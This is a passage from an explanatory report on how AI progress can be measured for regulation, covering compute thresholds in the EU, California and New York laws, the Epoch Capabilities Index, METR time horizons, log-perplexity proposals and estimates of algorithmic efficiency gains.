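These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of actual operations is probably higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The estimates are also imprecise. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. Still, final runs accounted for less than half of the spending at three very different companies.

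Whether reinforcement learning counts toward training compute depends on the definition. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024, but the growth of reinforcement learning has made it a poor guide. Even then, they reported that improvements after pretraining could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

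Even when a compute total includes reinforcement learning, it gives that stage less weight than its share of the cost. Much of reinforcement learning consists of the model generating attempts at problems, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and at most 20% for reinforcement learning, so an hour of reinforcement learning usually adds fewer FLOP to the total than an hour of pretraining on the same chip.

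Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers, which is known as distillation. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. Leaving it out would let a developer train a huge model privately and release a small model derived from it with a low compute figure. Including it is hard when the two models belong to different companies. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, and MiniMax would have no way of knowing how much compute went into Claude.

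Finally, training compute omits the compute a model uses while answering. Reasoning models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer, so a model's performance can vary while its training compute stays the same. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores.

### Total R&D compute as an alternative

Developers couldn't lower a measure of all R&D compute by shifting work from pretraining to a later stage. It is probably also the better indicator of how hard a company is pushing the frontier, since it includes the experiments that produce new algorithms.

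R&D compute is much less useful for deciding which models to test, because it describes a company rather than a model. A company that follows the leaders can also skip many of their experiments by learning from their published work or from seeing what is possible. It could then build a model as capable as last year's best with far less R&D compute than the original developer needed.

The total also depends on accounting choices. The press reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the year's research compute $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. Had it assumed four years, the total would be $7 billion. Research agents also make the total ambiguous, because when a company runs its own model to write code for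 the next one, the computation is inference but its purpose is R&D.

Only the developer can reliably separate the compute it uses for research from the compute it uses to serve customers. A cloud company knows how many chip-hours it has rented out, and Heim and Koessler argue that it could verify a customer's compute use without revealing trade secrets. However, its bills don't necessarily show what the customer did with the chips, and a developer like Google, which uses its own chips, has no outside supplier that a regulator could ask. Companies disclose some of this information to investors when they go public. Z.ai's prospectus, for example, covered what it paid other companies for R&D compute but did not separately report spending on its own hardware. A regulator that wanted to use R&D compute as an indicator would have to require developers to report it under a common definition and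 probably audit their records.

### The thresholds in law

Three laws use training compute to determine which models or developers have extra duties. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. |
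| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report on the model when releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. |

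A developer may exceed any of these thresholds, for example by training a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, if it fulfils the duties that apply. The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Still, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the number to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with limited resources need a clear cut-off.

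The laws define training compute broadly. The EU Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would therefore cross California's threshold, but it would fall short if only pretraining counted, as Heim and Koessler recommended. Distillation is harder to cover. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of over $5 million, though the governor later negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53.

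A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The projection may prove too high if other developers can build leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Anthropic has.

### Training compute as a first filter

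Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter, an easy way to choose which models to examine more closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) makes much the same case, but Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support.

The main advantage of measuring compute is that developers can estimate it before a large training run begins, because they have to choose the model's size, gather the data and reserve the chips first. They can therefore notify a regulator in advance, and the regulator can later check the estimate against the cloud company's records. By contrast, a capability test can't be run until the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until release.

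Compute gives useful early notice only if it is related to capability. For this link, Pistillo and colleagues rely on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. The error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but practical abilities are less predictable. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If the jumps are real, they are a reason to examine unusually large models before anyone knows what they can do.

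A compute threshold also spares small companies, since a training run large enough to reach it costs many millions of dollars. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities instead would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so compute thresholds may soon become obsolete. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites her work on two likely errors: small models with harmful capabilities could escape scrutiny, and large but harmless ones could overwhelm evaluators.

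Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They argue that a threshold only has to select models for examination, and that the results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. This is a good answer for large, harmless models, because if one crosses the threshold, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation, which is usually cheap compared with the training run.

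This answer is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never selects them for examination. The Anthropic disclosure makes this a practical problem for the state laws. Even if one very large model brings a company under SB 53, the company's duty to publish a report on each new model applies only to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. If McCandlish's figures include reinforcement learning, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt from that duty. They probably all crossed the EU's lower threshold, since Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

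Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests if compute becomes a worse proxy, and Transformer's article suggests extending coverage to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. Both would help, but they give up some of the filter's main advantage, because a regulator would have to wait until a model is finished and work out which of the many smaller models to test.

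## Measuring capability

A regulator who wants to identify capable models that took little compute to train has to measure capability directly. A single test eventually stops being useful, because once the best models get nearly everything right, it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. OpenAI proposes a much older statistic, which measures how well a model predicts text.

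### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from scores on about 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Few models have taken all of them, so a simple average would penalise a model that took mostly hard ones. Epoch AI instead uses a version of item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

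expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope, a, is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, should score 50%. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks those two took.

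The equation uses only the difference between C and D, so the data cannot determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores on such a scale can be meaningfully compared by their difference but not by their ratio.

For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the equation gives these scores.

| Model's capability | Expected score |
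|---|---|
| 130 | 27% |
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 95% |
| 180 | 98% |

Going from 130 to 140 on the index adds 23 percentage points to the benchmark score, which is easy to detect, but going from 170 to 180 adds only 3, which a few mistakes in the answer key could hide. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered therefore shows that a new model is strong but gives little idea of how strong. The index needs a steady supply of harder tests, and its top scores are least certain when few models have taken those tests.

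Each new result also changes the fit, so a model's score can move long after its release. Suppose a model scores 170, as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new test results widen the estimated gap between those two reference models by 10%, the third model drops to about 168, because the reference scores are fixed at 130 and 150. A law with a limit of 169 would have forbidden this model before the update and allowed it afterwards. Legislators could write one edition of the index into the law, but that edition would lack the newest and hardest benchmarks.

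GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on this scale, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI dates an acceleration to April 2024, when frontier progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Fist and Khan found no further acceleration by August 2026. If the rate held, the best models that month scored around 165.

A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. One model could gain 10 points through mathematics and coding alone, and another through knowledge of biology. The second might be much more dangerous because, as Fist and Khan argue, biological defences are hard to build. The index is better suited to tracking the general pace of progress than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to build or release.

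### METR's time horizon

METR expresses capability in human working time. For its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from decisions of a few seconds to research problems of eight hours or more. Skilled people did many of the tasks while METR timed them, and METR estimated times for others. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

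chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a task takes a person and k is the steepness of the curve. The model's 50% time horizon is h, since the chance of success is one half when t equals h.

METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, were close to a curve with h = 60 minutes and k = 1. On that curve, the model succeeds on 94% of four-minute tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. These times do not measure how long the agent itself takes, which is often much less.

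The paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in 2024 and early 2025. The difference matters for limiting the rate of progress, because the horizon becomes 3.3 times as long after a year at the slower rate and eight times as long at the faster one.

The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks first. At the end of 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. At 80%, OpenAI's model led, with 32 minutes to Anthropic's 27. Someone worried about an agent that needs to break into a network only once in several attempts would look at the 50% figure, or one for an even lower success rate. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about the 80% figure.

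An agent's horizon may overstate how much real work it can do. The people METR timed were skilled but usually new to the project. In a METR comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix the same problems. An agent with a one-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only what an experienced employee does in 3 to 12 minutes. METR also scores most tasks automatically, which can overstate the agents' ability. In a small follow-up study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 realistic tasks, but none of it was good enough to use without further work.

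In 2026 the measure reached its ceiling because METR had too few long tasks. In January METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks it needed more. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours. METR later lowered the central estimate, but the correction was small compared with the width of the range.

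A simplified case shows how such wide ranges arise. Suppose the 20 longest tasks in the set take 16 hours each, and a model completes more than half of them. Its 50% horizon must then be longer than any task it has tried, so the estimate depends on how steeply the curve falls beyond the data.

| Successes in 20 tasks | Horizon if k = 1 | Horizon if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 hours | 31 hours |
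| 14 | 37 hours | 66 hours |

Two more successes and a flatter curve would nearly triple the model's estimated time horizon. A statistical assumption would therefore determine whether a legal limit of 40 hours applied to this model.

Longer tasks, the obvious remedy, are slow and expensive to build. At $100 an hour, having three skilled people attempt each of 30 tasks that take 160 hours would cost $1.44 million, excluding the cost of testing any models. Each attempt would take four working weeks, and if horizons kept doubling every four months, the new tasks would not stay hard for long.

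### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, a measure he believes will not lose its usefulness in this way, and base common limits partly on it. He did not say what the first limit should be, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Log-perplexity, which is the pretraining loss discussed earlier, uses the probabilities p that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

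log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.60. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 1.8, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 1.8 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

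Perplexity comes from speech recognition. DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, traces it to a 1977 paper by Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM. Engineers at the time judged the difficulty of a recognition task by its vocabulary size. Jelinek's group pointed out that a thousand-word task is much easier if some words nearly always follow certain others, and perplexity takes such patterns into account.

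OpenAI published a graph of its models' log-perplexity from GPT-3.5 onwards. Microsoft later published a figure for its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test set.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | (not an OpenAI model) |
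| Recent OpenAI models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model OpenAI used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Levels he expects models to reach next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major capabilities, as yet unknown |

The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms, as DoNews does. Small differences in loss compound over a passage. When the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 37% to 47%, and the probability of a whole 100-token passage rises about ten-billion-fold.

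Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly draws them out, so he considers progress in prediction the main source of surprising new capabilities. He also points out that benchmarks go out of date. Testing GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely mastered the ones in use when GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out. Log-perplexity can keep improving until a model predicts the text as well as possible.

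There is less evidence that particular levels of log-perplexity lead to particular capabilities. OpenAI's models improved in many ways at once over these years, so almost any measure of progress would have correlated with their abilities. Pachocki himself stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A limit at 0.70 might stop development just before a dangerous capability appears, or some way after it.

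Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. If the floor for OpenAI's test set is 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes 21% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half. If the floor is 0.3, the two falls remove 12% and 17%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, even though each small gain will bring a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a rule that allowed the same fall in log-perplexity every year would permit faster and faster progress.

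### What log-perplexity misses

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the blogger thezvi on Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI's perplexity graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is far more capable. The post concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This fits Epoch AI's account that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5.

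Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do but does not improve its log-perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's log-perplexity, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored about as well on this measure as the later GPT-5.5, but allowed GPT-5.2 and most of the progress of those years.

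Since GPT-5.3, OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again. Pachocki describes a steep acceleration in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no recent acceleration as of August. The two measures may disagree partly because OpenAI's log-perplexity graph includes later or unreleased models. Another possible reason is that faster pretraining gains replaced slower post-training gains. A regulator who tracked only log-perplexity would have seen a standstill followed by a surge, while one who tracked the index would have seen steady growth.

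O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that how well a model predicts text is not cleanly related to risk. He argues that log-perplexity cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to outside services, and that checks should instead test agents' behaviour in isolated environments. This is a good reason not to make log-perplexity the only condition for continuing training. The objection is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which combines perplexity with other measurements and uses safety milestones to decide when developers may go further.

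The measure also has an advantage over training compute because it reflects algorithmic improvements in pretraining. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said this made it much better than compute alone, though he was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing. His colleague Ajeya Cotra called it a natural measure to track and build limits around.

### Comparing one developer's models with another's

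Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same million bytes of code equally well, but developer A's tokenizer, the program that divides up the text, produces 250,000 tokens and developer B's produces 200,000 longer ones. If A's model has a log-perplexity of 0.80, B's has 1.00, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. This gap comes entirely from the tokenizers, yet it is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the model that did so well at mathematics.

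Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that developers may need to report bits per byte instead. This figure is the log-perplexity multiplied by the number of tokens, divided by the natural logarithm of 2 to convert to bits, and divided again by the number of bytes in the text. Both developers in the example then get 0.29 bits per byte. Anyone with the test text and the tokenizer can easily do this conversion.

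Differences in test data are harder to remove. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most, but he left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities. In the same way, another company's model could be excellent at biology but score badly on OpenAI's code if it was trained mainly on prose. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage if their training data include other code in the company's style.

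Microsoft could avoid most of these difficulties. OpenAI gave it permission to report a result on the test set, and MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, so Suleyman considers the numbers directly comparable. He placed the model in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But he called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and said the industry would need different test sets. OpenAI is unlikely to show its internal code to every competitor, and a test set that many companies hold could end up in someone's training data. An independent body could keep the text secret and run the tests itself, although developers would have to give that body access to their base models.

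Comparisons between one company's models over time avoid only some of these problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer when it introduced GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would get a worse score, 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the graph would hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A missing correction would not explain the steep improvement in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

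Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worries more broadly that the shape of the graph is a product of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. OpenAI could test the idea by plotting the same models' bits per byte on several other texts that it kept out of training. If the bend in 2026 appeared on all of them, Ord's explanation would be much less likely.

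### Measuring early enough, and from outside

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can measure capability only after some of the training is done. Under a capability limit, a developer may therefore find out that it has exceeded the limit only when the dangerous model already exists and someone could steal or misuse it.

Log-perplexity is the easiest measure of capability to check against a limit, because developers can measure it throughout pretraining and often forecast it. OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical paper on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer could therefore estimate beforehand whether a run would cross a limit on loss, but would find it much harder to forecast what the model could do at that loss.

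The Epoch index and METR's time horizon give later warning because both depend on what a model can do after post-training. Developers can reduce the risk of overshooting a limit by testing unfinished versions, but they would still need a margin for later improvements, such as better tools for agents or more time to reason. The right size for that margin is uncertain, as the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests.

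Limited access to models is a problem for all of these measures. Epoch AI's index relies mostly on models that outsiders can use, and METR needs a developer's permission to test a model before release. Public scores may therefore lag behind the best internal models. OpenAI's graph includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, but OpenAI made the measurement itself and no outsider has published a check of it.

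Other developers have disclosed less. At the end of November, Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. It argued that the figures did not need to be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next matters most. Anthropic may have had legal reasons to wait, since it had recently sold shares to the public and securities rules restricted what it could say until 14 December. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic already contains perplexity scores, though he has no inside information.

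Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on a ChinaTalk podcast in September 2026 that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still thought pacing was a better idea than a pause. His claim about measurement was hard to dispute at the time because METR's tasks had become too short and no leading developer had published its pretraining losses. Microsoft's result two months later showed that two companies can compare base models when they share a test set and a tokenizer. It didn't show how the finished models compare, or whether either company has an unreported model that is stronger.

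## Measuring efficiency and effective compute

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers need to know both a model's training compute and its capability. They express a gain in efficiency as the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because it also covers gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore uses "software progress" instead.

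### Separating better methods from more compute

Researchers estimate how much of the improvement in capability comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. They do this because they don't train full-sized models with outdated methods just to see how much compute those models would need.

Suppose a developer trained two models with the same methods in 2025. One used 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 50, and the other used 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 60, so ten times the compute added 10 points. In 2026 the developer trains a model with improved methods and 10²⁵ FLOP, and it scores 65, so the better methods added 5 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, gaining those 5 points from compute alone would have taken √10, or about 3.2, times as much compute. Efficiency therefore rose about 3.2-fold in a year, and a score of 60 should now take about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

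Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this calculation for real models. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but a different scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models of the same generation share a training recipe, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. The researchers then worked out b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

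This result is very sensitive to k. In the invented example, if ten times the compute had been worth only 5 points, the same improvement in methods would have counted as a tenfold gain in efficiency. The actual estimate is fourfold a year with k from the Llama 2 models alone, and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. The confidence intervals for the three generations run from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The paper's division of the whole field's progress between compute and methods therefore depends on twelve models from one company.

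A simpler approach needs no estimate of k. The researcher picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute needed falls. But there are usually only a few such models at each level, so one unusual model can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would amount to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Epoch AI doubts that the difference reflects real progress in software, and xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

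### The published estimates

The standard reference is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this work and gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. With updated data, Epoch AI puts the 95% range at 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

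Ho has since acknowledged a serious objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The 2024 analysis assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the analysis can confuse the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute. Ho wrote that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reached a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the lowest compute used to reach various levels of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, by models released from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards levels with more data was 57-fold, or roughly 60.

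In the full post on LessWrong, the estimated fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability level ranges from about twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold a year at another. Some trend lines connect only two models. The 30,000-fold line starts with Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute or less, and the post says that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Its overall estimate, which accounts for earlier research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

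Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B largely accounted for the results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. He withdrew the objection after seeing that, without those two models, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44.

Two of Shah's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which can raise scores more than usefulness. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, so they need less training compute for a given score but more compute for each answer. MIRI's own check illustrates the second problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold gain in a year. But the newer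 model wrote so much more text while reasoning that it cost more to run, which offset part of the saving in training. Shah still agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress. He forecast about 13-fold for the following year, compared with MIRI's 20-fold.

Estimates from 2026 still differ on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating progress shared by all developers from advantages particular to individual companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods studied, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is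 about tenfold a year. It comes from Ho, who calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his number might change from day to day.

| Source | Evidence | Method | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Hundreds of models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | Statistical model | About 3-fold (95% range 1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores from 38 benchmarks; k from 12 Llama models | Statistical model | About 6-fold (1 to 50 across Llama generations) |
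| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Falling compute records | 16- to 60-fold; overall judgement 20-fold (80% range 2 to 200) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Statistical model | About 3.5-fold, shared progress only |
| Epoch AI | Earlier studies | Judgement | About 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) |

The differences matter for forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating with no additional compute or human researchers. Research kept accelerating in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would reduce uncertainty about the outcome more than knowing all the model's other inputs together.

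### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things, catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model developers can build with a given amount of compute.

Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can learn from the leaders and use the leaders' models to produce training data. Catch-up progress is also easier to measure, because researchers only need to observe later models that reach the same score. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well older methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone used with them. MIRI explicitly presents its 16- to 60-fold figure as an estimate of catch-up progress.

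Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer needed to score 15% (adjusted for guessing) on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold over the period they studied. Among all developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. At the frontier, by contrast, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

That last figure probably exaggerates the importance of compute. The study's frontier starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although the much stronger GPT-4 was already available, and ends with GPT-4.5. By the study's figures, the leading models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold over that span. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only 3 to 19 times as much compute as GPT-4. If the frontier started with GPT-4, more of the improvement would be attributed to better methods.

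### Gains that depend on scale

Some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations to see how much each one helped. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the main type of language model before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

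Most of the other innovations tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including that of the switch to Transformers, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement at small scale, but a model with all the innovations was only 7.9 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They estimated that efficiency had improved about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, which both help more at larger scale, together improved efficiency about 1,300-fold. All other changes multiplied the gain by 2.6. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

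If this is right, the measured growth in efficiency partly results from growth in compute. Suppose developers train larger and larger models with the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency appears to rise 63% a year without any new invention, because LSTMs fall further behind as scale increases. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the models are always about twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero. Any official efficiency figure would therefore need a stated baseline.

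The evidence for this explanation is limited. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 rest on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains from scale. Better data is a more likely cause.

### Data and distillation

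If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs seem too similar to explain such a gap. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement came from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and examples generated by other models.

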